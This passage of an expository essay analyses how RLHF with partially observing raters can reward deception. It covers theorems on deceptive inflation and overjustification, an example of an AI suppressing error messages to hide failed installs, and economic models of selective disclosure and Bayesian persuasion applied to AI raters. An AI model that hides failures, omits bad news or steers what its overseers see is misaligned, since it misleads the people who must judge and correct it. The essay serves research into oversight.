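Holding $s'$ fixed and going through every possible $s$ yields $G_{\text{obs}}$ for all sequences, up to a constant that changes no ranking. So the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$. If $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the sequences that a policy $\pi$ produces, training maximises

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}(s)] \quad\text{instead of}\quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(s)].$$

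With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good its behaviour looks to the rater (Proposition 4.1 of the paper). The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Observations are deterministic if a given state always looks the same. The proof needs this because with random observations the designers see a choice probability averaged over many samples, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. With random photographs of the districts, the fitted reward model ranked plan B first, but a policy that maximised $J_{\text{obs}}$ would pick plan A, because the estimates for plan B average only −3.07. RLHF can therefore fail to maximise how good things look on average when observations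 are random.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a sequence in either direction. The paper defines an overestimation error and an underestimation error, at most one of which is above zero for any sequence:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

Averaging them over the sequences that a policy produces gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$.

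A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error (the rater overestimates it more) and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ (it looks better to her). Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because they follow a philosophical definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require the AI to intend to mislead anybody.

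A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value $J$ are both lower than the reference policy's. The paper's example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work instead, the adviser learns more about what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to plan.

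Theorem 4.5 compares a truly best policy, $\pi^*$, with a policy that RLHF picks, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose that observations are deterministic, that $\pi^*$ does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and that $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ does not maximise $J$. Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For every sequence, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, and averaging over a policy's sequences gives

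$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right side goes up. The left side must go up too, so either the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because $J$ has also fallen.

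The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix omits the condition that $\pi^*$ does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and without it the theorem can fail. Suppose two outcomes worth 1 and 0 look identical, and the rater is sure she is seeing the better one. She then values both at 1, so RLHF may select the worse one. She overestimates that outcome by 1, but this isn't deceptive inflation as defined, because the outcome looks no better to her than the other one. It isn't overjustification either, because she underestimates neither outcome.

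### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an AI that installs software and a rater who reads the log. The AI first installs graphics drivers, worth 1. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computing. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The AI can also run the CUDA installation with a command that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. Because the rater dislikes concealment, a hidden failure is worth $-5 - r$, where $r \ge 0$ is the penalty for hiding it.

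If the log reports the drivers and nothing else, the AI may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the failure, for a total of $-4 - r$. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. Her estimate for this log is

$$(1-p_H)\times 1 + p_H(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

When a failure does show up in the log, she knows the total is 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than logging it if

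$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

This threshold doesn't depend on $p$, the chance that the installation succeeds, because the two ways of installing CUDA differ only when it fails. With a penalty of 1, the AI does better by hiding failures unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals one. The threshold falls to 50% with a penalty of 5 and to 10% with a penalty of 45. However strongly a rater dislikes concealment, the penalty has no effect if they never suspect it.

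If the installation succeeds half the time, the penalty is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 50%, the three policies compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True value $J$ | Estimated value $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the policy that hides errors. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, while the rater correctly judges the policy that logs errors, so this is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors instead of logging them loses $(1-p)r$ in true value, which is only half a point here but grows with the penalty.

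If suspicion is above the threshold, RLHF picks the policy that logs errors, which is the right choice as long as the installation succeeds more than a third of the time. If it succeeds less often, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Suppose the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater sees a silent log and estimates it at −4.4. Installing CUDA and logging errors is worth −2.5, and she estimates it correctly. RLHF therefore picks an installation that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification, because the policy that logs errors looks better to the rater than a silent log she distrusts.

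Less suspicious raters would not help, because RLHF would then pick the policy that hides errors. However suspicious the raters are, RLHF never picks the policy that stops after the drivers if the installation has any chance of success. When a hidden attempt fails, the log looks exactly as if the AI had stopped, and when it succeeds, the log shows a success. So a hidden attempt always looks better on average than stopping.

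### Paying for a verbose log

In the second example the AI has installed Python and can go on to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time the default settings log only errors, so a successful install leaves nothing in the log. A "verbose" option also reports successes, but it fills the log with text that the rater would rather not read. Counting from after Python is installed, success is worth 5, failure −1, and success with the verbose option $5 - r$, where $r$ is the penalty for the extra text.

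Silence can now mean that NumPy went in quietly or that the AI didn't try. Let $p_D$ be the rater's trust, the probability she gives to a quiet success. If the installation succeeds half the time and $r = 1$, the figures are:

| After installing Python | True value | Estimated value, 90% trust | Estimated value, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
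| Install NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting rater gives the AI credit for work it hasn't done, so RLHF trains the AI to stop. A distrustful rater gives too little credit for quiet work, so RLHF trains the AI to clutter the log, which is overjustification. The switch comes at a trust of 30% here, and in general at $\frac{1}{5}(p(6-r)-1)$. The quiet installation is actually the best policy, but RLHF doesn't produce it at any level of trust, because a successful quiet installation looks the same to the rater as stopping, and an attempt risks a visible failure.

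The policy of stopping also shows that an AI can meet the definition of "overjustification" without justifying anything. Stopping is deceptive inflation because the rater with 90% trust overestimates its value by 4.5. It is also overjustification because it has a lower true value than the quiet installation and no underestimation error, since the rater can't underestimate successes that never happen.

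Lang and colleagues simulated both examples. A program stood in for the rater and supplied choice probabilities for every pair of sequences. A reward model learned one number for each state from these probabilities, and a planning algorithm found the policy with the highest total. As the researchers varied the penalty and the rater's belief, the CUDA agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy agent also matched its formula, except in four settings where it chose verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop, possibly because no fixed numbers for the states add up to this rater's estimates and the reward model could only approximate them. The simulations confirm the algebra but are not evidence of how suspicious real raters are.

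### When no way of rating would help

In both examples, the rater could perhaps have steered the training better with a strategy such as giving silent logs a higher mark than her honest estimate. The paper includes a small case in which no such strategy works. An AI can aim at one of three outcomes, $a$, $b$ or $c$. Outcomes $b$ and $c$ look identical to the rater, and $a$ looks different. An attempt at $c$ occasionally ends in $a$. The best policy is to aim at $c$.

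Whatever rule the rater follows, she can't distinguish $b$ from $c$, so the reward model gives both the same score. If that score is higher than $a$'s, the AI aims at $b$, because $b$ is the more reliable way to get the same appearance. If it is lower, the AI aims at $a$. The AI has no reason to prefer $c$ in either case, and it doesn't choose the quiet NumPy installation for the same reason.

Designers can't reliably detect trouble by looking for outcomes that raters overestimate, because the theorem concerns changes relative to the best policy, and raters can overestimate the best policy too. Suppose outcomes worth 10 and 8 look alike, as do outcomes worth 2 and 0, and the rater thinks each member of a pair is equally likely. She then values either outcome in the first pair at 9 and either outcome in the second at 1. If aiming for the outcome worth 10 leads to the one worth 0 half the time,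 the best policy is to aim for the outcome worth 8. RLHF selects that policy too, even though she overestimates it by a point.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose an excellent outcome worth 10 looks the same to the rater as a disaster worth −100, and an outcome worth 6 looks the same as one worth 4. Suppose also that aiming for the 4 occasionally ends in the disaster, while aiming for the 6 always succeeds. The rater values either outcome in the first pair at −45 and either outcome in the second at 5. Aiming for the 6 always gets a 5, while aiming for the 4 sometimes gets −45, so RLHF favours the 6. The rater slightly underestimates that outcome, but the AI has passed up the 10 because she might mistake it for a disaster. Lang and colleagues give versions of both cases, without the numbers.

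### A rater who knows the policy

All these failures disappear if the rater knows exactly which policy the AI follows, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly from both. In that case $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for every policy.

In the CUDA example with a success rate of one half and a penalty of 1, suppose she knows that the AI always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors. Then a silent log can only come from a hidden failure, so she values it at −5. Her average estimate is half of 11 plus half of −5, or 3, which is the policy's true value. If she knows instead that the AI always stops after the drivers, she values the same silent log at 1, which is also correct.

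Her estimate of a single log can still be wrong. Suppose the AI stops half the time and otherwise makes a hidden attempt. Half of all runs leave a silent log because the AI stopped, and a quarter because it failed. She therefore gives a silent log a one-third probability of hiding a failure, and values it at −1. This is 2 points too low when the AI stopped and 4 points too high when it failed. The errors cancel on average because the AI stops twice as often as it fails.

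They cancel for any policy, because averaging the rater's beliefs over the observations, weighted by how often the policy produces them, gives the actual distribution of sequences under that policy. This is a general property of Bayesian reasoning. A rater like this could work out the policy's average return without the logs.

Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In the rest of the paper, the rater uses the same rule to turn observations into beliefs for every policy. She is also stateless, so earlier comparisons don't affect how she judges later ones. As training moves the AI from logging errors to hiding them, she interprets a log with no error messages just as she did before. A real rater might grow suspicious after finding one hidden error, and how people reason about missing evidence is an empirical question.

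### What a learner can recover

Part of the trouble is that standard RLHF wrongly assumes the rater sees everything. A learner that had the rater's belief rule $B$ could use it to infer her values from her choices, in some cases completely.

In one of the paper's examples the observations are noisy but never blank. Two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and each looks like the other a third of the time. The rater knows this and considers both equally likely beforehand. When she sees what looks like the worse outcome, her estimate is $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(2) = 0$. When she sees what looks like the better one, it is 1. The outcomes' values differ by 3, but her estimates differ by only 1. A learner that knows the error rate can multiply by 3 to recover the original gap, even if it doesn't know what she saw each time.

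Blank logs are harder because different sequences produce the same observations every time. Theorem 5.2 describes exactly what a learner can recover in general. It supposes that the learner knows $B$ and has unlimited comparisons. Then the return functions that fit all the rater's choices are exactly those of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. Under the rater's belief, $G'$ must average zero for every observation, so that adding it changes none of her estimates. And like $G$ itself, $G'$ must be a sum of rewards for individual states. The paper calls the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine $G$ up to a constant, and the learner can find the truly best policy. Otherwise no amount of further data of the same kind will tell the learner which candidate is right.

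In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI used the command that hides errors. Suppose both kinds of success are really worth 10, and the rater thinks them equally likely when she sees a success. Even a learner that models the rater perfectly could just as well conclude that a success is worth 110 with the hiding command and −90 without it, because the average is still 10. An AI trained on those values would always use the hiding command.

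In the NumPy example the ambiguity vanishes, although the rater can't tell a quiet success from an AI that stopped. The reason is that the learner can compute the value of stopping after Python from three sequences that she does see clearly:

- the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy,
- minus the value of failing to install NumPy without Python,
- plus the value of doing nothing at all.

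The failures cancel, leaving the value of Python alone. The learner then takes the rater's estimate of the silent log, subtracts the part due to stopping, and gets the value of a quiet success. This works only because the model assumes that value is a sum of fixed rewards for states. If a failure were worse after Python was installed than before, the subtraction would give a wrong answer.

Timing can also resolve an ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, two states look the same to the rater but tend to last for different lengths of time. A short gap in the clear observations makes one state more likely than the other, while a longer gap leaves them equally likely. The rater's judgements of short and long gaps give the learner two different averages of the same two rewards, from which it can work out both. This example requires the rater to know the AI's policy.

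If some ambiguity remains, a learner that models the rater's belief can do worse than standard RLHF. Suppose two outcomes of equal value look alike to the rater, and a third, better one looks different. Standard RLHF correctly favours the third, since the rater's estimates happen to be correct. A learner that models her belief can infer only the average value of the first two. It may settle on a solution in which one of them is extremely good and the other extremely bad, and then pursue the one it rates as extremely good. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among the candidate solutions, or how it should act cautiously when it can't.

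They also tested a learner of this kind, again with a simulated rater, a penalty of 1 and full knowledge of her belief:

| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF picks | Learner that knows the belief picks | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
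| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The informed learner found the best policy in three cases out of four. The failure in the first row fits the theory, since the CUDA example is ambiguous. The second row is also ambiguous, and the researchers attribute the learner's success there to luck. The theory therefore guarantees only the two NumPy results.

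### When the belief is slightly wrong

Nobody knows a real rater's belief exactly. Theorem 5.4 deals with small mistakes about it, in cases where there is no ambiguity. Write the belief as a matrix $B$ with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence, and suppose the learner uses a matrix that differs from it by at most $\rho$, for small enough $\rho$. Then the return function it infers satisfies

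$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho\, \|G\| \cdot XY(12XY^2 + 1).$$

$Y$ measures how much the rater's estimates can change when value changes. $X$ is large when some change in value would barely alter her estimates, so the learner has to magnify small differences. The error and the loss from following the policy that the learner estimates to be best both shrink to zero as $\rho$ does.

The bound is loose. In the example with two noisy outcomes, $X$ is 9 and $Y$ is 1, so the factor after $\|G\|$ is 981. A mistake of only 0.001 about the belief then allows an error 98% of the size of the true values. For simple cases like this, the paper also has a tighter bound, with a factor of 18. The actual error can be even smaller. If the signs are right two thirds of the time but the learner thinks they are right 70% of the time, it infers a gap of 2.5 between the outcomes instead of 3 and still ranks them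 correctly.

But in the same example, small mistakes would be serious if the signs were right only 51% of the time. The rater's estimates would then hardly differ, and the learner would have to multiply the gap between them by 50. A learner that assumed the signs were right 49% of the time would rank the outcomes in the wrong order. The theorem shows that a nearly correct model of the rater is good enough in principle, but how close it has to be depends on how informative her observations are.

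### Beliefs about features

A more basic problem is that people don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. A rater reading a log thousands of lines long will think that the installation probably worked and that the AI may have cut a corner. Lang and colleagues suggested modelling raters' expectations about features like these instead, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) developed the idea.

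In this version, each sequence has some amount of each feature the rater cares about, and its true value is the sum of these amounts weighted by how much she likes each feature. When she sees an observation, she forms a belief about how much of each feature is present, and her rating is the same weighted sum with the believed amounts in place of the true ones. The value of a sequence no longer has to be a sum of rewards for single states.

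This also covers a rater who sees everything but doesn't understand it. For example, she may see every line of a mathematical proof the AI produces and still be wrong about whether it is correct. In the earlier model, all her errors came from missing observations.

One of their examples comes from early work on learning from human feedback, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and people rated it well. A learner with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs can attribute the good rating to grasping, which they thought they saw, rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

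Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears when every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed in, across all the observations she rates. In the district example, suppose the features are good streets and atrocities. If no photograph ever makes the rater believe that an atrocity took place, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds atrocities. Her ratings of a few photographs that do make her believe it would provide that information, and those photographs could come from a simulation made for the purpose.

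A learner that knew both weights could give plan B its true value without the rater seeing the ten bad districts. But it would have to detect the atrocities itself, because the theory assumes the learner knows which features each sequence really has. The theory also assumes the learner knows which features the rater thinks in terms of and how she forms her beliefs about them.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write all this down for a real person, so they relax the requirement. A substitute model is good enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of ratings that the true model could produce, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Its features can differ from the rater's concepts, as long as a linear map translates them into hers and agrees with her beliefs about what she observes. They propose building the substitute from the internal representations of a large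 AI model, because researchers have already found linear maps from those representations to concepts that people recognise. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave the empirical work to others.

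## What a judge can infer from what is not shown

The rater in the formal model interprets what a log leaves out by a fixed rule, and training teaches the AI to exploit that rule. But a real rater might ask why the AI showed her so little, and separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom suggest she could learn a great deal by asking. They showed that a seller who cannot lie gains nothing by withholding information, because sensible buyers assume the worst. If raters reason like those buyers, an AI would gain nothing by leaving an atrocity out of its report, and the case against learning from selected samples would lose one of its main premises.

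### How silence unravels

Suppose an AI's outcome is good (worth 9), middling (6) or terrible (0), with equal probability. The AI knows which it is. It can show the rater a record that proves the outcome's value or show nothing, but it cannot forge a record. The rater marks each outcome at its expected value given what she has seen, and the AI wants a high mark.

If AIs never showed their records, the rater would give every outcome the average of the three values, which is 5. An AI with a good outcome would then do better to show its record and get a 9. Once all the good outcomes come with records, an outcome without one must be middling or terrible, so the rater gives it a 3. An AI with a middling outcome then does better to show its record and get a 6. Only the terrible outcomes are then left without records, and the rater gives them a 0. Economists call this process unravelling, and it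 ends with every outcome rated at its true value, including the ones the rater never sees.

Vagueness doesn't help the AI either. If a record proves only that an outcome is at least middling, the rater treats the outcome as a 6, because an AI with a good outcome would have proved that it was good. In general, she assumes the worst outcome consistent with what the AI has proved.

Training can teach the AI what to show and what to hide even if the AI never follows this reasoning. If raters give silence a 0, policies that show their records score at least as well as policies that hide them, and usually better. If raters give silence a 5, the best-scoring policy shows the good and middling outcomes and hides the terrible ones. The average mark is then 6.67 while the average true value is 5, and the hidden terrible outcomes account for the whole difference. So the unravelling result doesn't settle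 whether omission raises the AI's score, because that depends on how raters mark silence.

### What the argument needs

The rater has to be able to check what the AI shows her. She may be able to check a log that the operating system writes, but not a summary that the AI writes about its own work. If an AI with a terrible outcome can claim a 9 as easily as any other AI, she learns nothing from the claim.

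She also has to know that the AI has the facts. Suppose it has a record only half the time, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and otherwise has nothing to show. Silence now comes from AIs without a record, whose outcomes average 5, and from AIs hiding a terrible one. These make up a half and a sixth of all cases, so a rater who reasons perfectly values silence at

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac16 \times 0}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac16} = 3.75.$$

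An AI with a middling outcome still shows its record, but one with a terrible outcome now gets 3.75 by withholding its record, which is more than it would get by showing it. The rater's marks are still right on average, because she undervalues the outcomes of AIs that really had nothing to show, and this offsets her overvaluing of the terrible ones.

A penalty for producing a record has a similar effect. If it takes 4 points off the mark, an AI with a middling outcome would get only 2 by showing the record, but 3 by showing nothing. It therefore shows nothing, as do the AIs with terrible outcomes. The verbose log in the NumPy example carried a penalty of this kind, since the rater disliked the extra text.

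Unravelling also requires that the AI can prove its whole case, which here would take a record of all 1,000 districts in a form the rater could check. Ten pleasant photographs of plan A prove only that ten districts are pleasant. A rater who assumed the worst about the rest would imagine 990 atrocities and value the plan at about −990 per district. She would give almost the same mark to plan B, and to plan C, which has no atrocities and no shortages. She would avoid plan B, but only because she would reject every plan.

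Finally, the AI has to know what the rater would count as bad news. The AI in Wentworth's example doesn't know that the rater would count mass graves as bad news, so it has no more reason to show an empty field in a peaceful world than to show a grave in a violent one. Even a very suspicious rater therefore can't learn anything from the absence of graves in a picture.

These conditions hold best for a narrow task with a fixed, checkable report, such as a list of tests with a pass or fail beside each. The rater can easily spot a blank beside a test and treat it as a fail. The conditions hold worst for a plan for a whole country, where nobody has a list of everything the report could have mentioned.

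### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Even where the conditions hold, the rater still has to draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely.

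The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted on their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information. So senders withheld information because they correctly expected receivers to judge the omission too favourably. An AI trained on ratings would learn to do the same without forming any expectation about people, as long as raters kept scoring omissions too highly.

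Jin and colleagues say the finding about receivers holds when there is no repeated feedback. A buyer who repeatedly gets bad goods from sellers who disclose little has a chance to learn, but raters of AI outcomes often don't. In the news case, the rater scores a world and never finds out that the killings continued, so nothing corrects what she inferred from the silence.

People played the senders here in place of AI systems, an approach that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends. It argues that only experiments can resolve uncertainties about human judges, and that researchers can have people play the AI's part instead of waiting for better systems. The drawback is that a person's skill at choosing what to leave out may differ from an AI's.

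### Averaging what is on the screen

Receivers may misread silence because they misjudge the sender's motives, can't do the arithmetic, or never think about the missing information. Enke (2020) designed the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* to separate some of these explanations. The sender was a computer following a known rule, so participants had no motives to guess at.

The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to bring the total to three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Participants who guessed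 "above" could therefore work out that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70.

In one round the participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Their average is 130. Filling in 70 for each of the two missing numbers gives

$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6} = 110,$$

which in this round was also the true answer. The median estimate was 120. In a control group the computer put the two 70s on the screen, so that participants had exactly the same information, and the median estimate was 110.

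Estimates differed between the groups in the same direction in all eight rounds, though in three of them the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Enke measures the error by a number $\chi$, which is 0 for a participant who accounts fully for the missing numbers and 1 for a participant who averages the visible ones. $\chi$ was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the group with missing numbers than in the control group, depending on the statistical method. The error also lowered expected earnings from the estimates, which were €6.33 in the group with missing numbers and €10.32 in the control group.

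Selection neglect means treating chosen evidence as if it had been drawn at random. A further version of the experiment showed that many of these participants made a cruder mistake and ignored the missing numbers altogether. In this version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four picked at random. If those four average 120, the best estimate for all eight is 110, because the missing numbers are expected to average 100. Participants still tended to answer with the average of the numbers they saw, about as often as when the computer had selected which to show.

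They could have done the sums. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of ten numbers that all came from above 100, or all from below, almost 80% got it right. What they lacked was the thought that something was missing, and three further comparisons support this reading:

- A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown cut the median $\chi$ from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30.
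- Messier numbers made neglect worse. In one version participants might see 130 four times, and in another 150, 104, 148 and 114. Any number missing after a guess of "above" had to be a 70 in both versions, yet $\chi$ was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the messy numbers.
- Having fewer numbers to average reduced neglect by a similar amount.

A rater reading thousands of lines of log has much more to attend to than four awkward numbers. The hint is encouraging because a line of text is easy to add, but it worked on people who knew exactly what kind of number was missing once they thought of it. A rater who remembers that 990 districts are missing from her photographs still doesn't know what is happening in them.

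In this experiment, some participants first did six practice rounds and learned the true answer each time, but their later estimates showed no less neglect. Six rounds with different numbers may be too few to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict the qualification in Jin and colleagues. But it suggests that occasional audits of a few outcomes would not be enough to make raters sceptical.

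### Two kinds of rater

The average was about one half, but participants were split. For 60% of them, the most frequent answer fitted either a full correction or none. About half the participants answered consistently enough to have a stable method, and 87% of those were at one of these two extremes. The participants without a stable method gave noisy answers that leaned towards neglect. People with better school grades neglected less, as did those who took longer, though the effect of time was small.

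This split affects how designers should collect ratings. Suppose all the raters knew enough to work out that plans like B, with its ten well-chosen photographs, are worth −3.07 on average, but only half did so and the other half gave the photographs their face value of 7. B's average mark would be about 2, well below the 6 that plan A deserves, so designers who averaged the marks would pick A. In a vote between the plans, B would get half the votes, and any rise in the share of raters who took the photographs at face value would put B ahead.

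Asking raters to confer may not correct this neglect. In an earlier set of experiments, which Enke treats as a replication, participants saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected information. They could then revise their own estimates but mostly didn't. These experiments used 15 draws instead of six and showed the same average neglect, the same split between types, and the same effects of the hint and of complexity.

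*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect, in participants who made investments after seeing how other people's had turned out. The bias was worse when the other people were more sophisticated. This makes sense if the visible investments are the ones that somebody thought worth making. Skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the visible projects make projects in general look better than they are by a wider margin. If the same holds for an AI that selects examples, raters who neglect selection would overestimate more as the AI got better at selecting, although nobody in this experiment was trying to mislead anyone.

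All of this evidence comes from games with modest stakes, and Enke's participants spent less than a minute on each estimate. Trained professional raters might do better. But Enke's participants knew the selection rule, faced no one trying to deceive them, and could name every possible missing number. Designers can rarely give raters any of these advantages.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Even if training produced a rater who never forgets what is missing and reasons perfectly about it, someone who controls what she can find out could still steer her decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain how in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using a courtroom example.

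A prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

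With no investigation she acquits everybody, because 30% is below 50%. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. But the prosecutor can do better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
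|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She makes no error of reasoning. Her beliefs average 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, exactly the true rate, just as the estimates of a rater who knows the policy are right on average in the formal model. (At exactly 50% she could go either way. The prosecutor can make sure of her by letting the investigation catch slightly fewer innocent people.)

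The investigation is worthless to her because it doesn't increase the number of correct verdicts. If she acquitted everyone without looking, she would be right 70 times in 100. With the investigation, 30 of her 60 convictions and all 40 of her acquittals are correct, which is also 70. Checking her acquittals would turn up no mistakes, because all the mistakes are among the convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that perfect reasoning restricts the prosecutor in only one way. If an investigation leads the judge to belief $\mu$ with probability $\tau(\mu)$, these beliefs must average out to the prior belief $\mu_0$:

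$$\sum_\mu \mu\,\tau(\mu) = \mu_0.$$

For any set of beliefs that averages to the judge's starting belief, some investigation produces it. The best one for the prosecutor can be found by plotting his payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there up. The lowest concave curve that never dips below this plot rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50%, then stays at 1. Its height at the judge's starting belief of 30% is 0.6, the largest conviction rate the prosecutor can get.

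The duty to report results doesn't stop the prosecutor, because he controls which results are produced. The unravelling argument assumes that the sender already has the facts and must decide whether to show them. An AI that chooses where to put the cameras, or which tests to run on its own software, is in the prosecutor's position. It can avoid producing damaging results and then hand over every result it has.

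### From verdicts to ratings

The numbers from the courtroom example also apply to a choice between plans. Suppose 30% of an AI's plans are worth 7 and the rest are worth 5. A rater compares each with plan A, which is worth 6, and always picks the plan with the higher expected value. The AI designs an inspection that passes every plan worth 7 and three in seven of those worth 5. Plans that pass are worth 6 on average, so with the same small adjustment as before, she picks them over plan A. She therefore chooses the AI's plan in close to 60% of the comparisons.

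If the designers fit one Bradley–Terry score to the AI's plans as a group, that score exceeds plan A's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet the AI's plans are worth only 5.6 on average. With a complete inspection, they would win 30% of the comparisons and score about 0.85 below plan A. If a rater took every pass at face value, the AI would win every comparison, because it could get a pass for every plan.

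Numerical marks remove the problem in this example. The rater gives 6 to the plans that pass and 5 to those that fail, which averages 5.6 whatever inspection the AI designs. Steering helps the AI only when the reward is not proportional to the rater's estimate. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender does best by revealing nothing if his payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, and by revealing everything if it is convex. A rating scale with a maximum is concave at the top. Suppose outcomes are worth 9 or 1 with equal chances and the highest possible mark is 5. An AI that reveals each outcome gets marks of 5 and 1, an average of 3, while one that reveals nothing gets the expected value, 5, every time. A minimum mark rewards disclosure instead, though such a minimum also let plan B beat plan A in the opening example.

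The prosecutor cannot change who is guilty, but the AI can change both its plans and the inspection. Under the best inspection, the share of comparisons it wins is twice the share of its plans that are worth 7, so it wins every comparison once half its plans are worth 7. After that, making better plans brings no more reward, even if the rater knows exactly how good the plans are. Under a complete inspection, improvement would keep earning reward until every plan was worth 7.

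An economist's LessWrong post, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, connects the model to worries about persuasive AI. One doubt raised on that page is whether anybody could list the possible states of the world that the model starts from, even for a narrow question such as how far a company's shares will rise next week. The doubt is fair, and it applies to the judge at least as much as to the prosecutor, because she needs the list to work out what a result means, while a system in training can find a flattering inspection without it, by trial and error.

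The model also assumes that the prosecutor knows how common guilt is, which he may not. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an experienced judge who does know this and a new prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If his predecessors won all those convictions with investigations like the one above, half the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and each acquittal was a close call, nearly 70% of all defendants could have been guilty. Designers who look only at how often raters approve of an AI's work face the same uncertainty. If perfectly rational raters approve 40% of the time, the work could be good in a fifth of cases or in more than two thirds. To narrow that range, the designers would have to know how the AI chose what the raters saw.

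## When the AI's choice of examples shapes the values it learns

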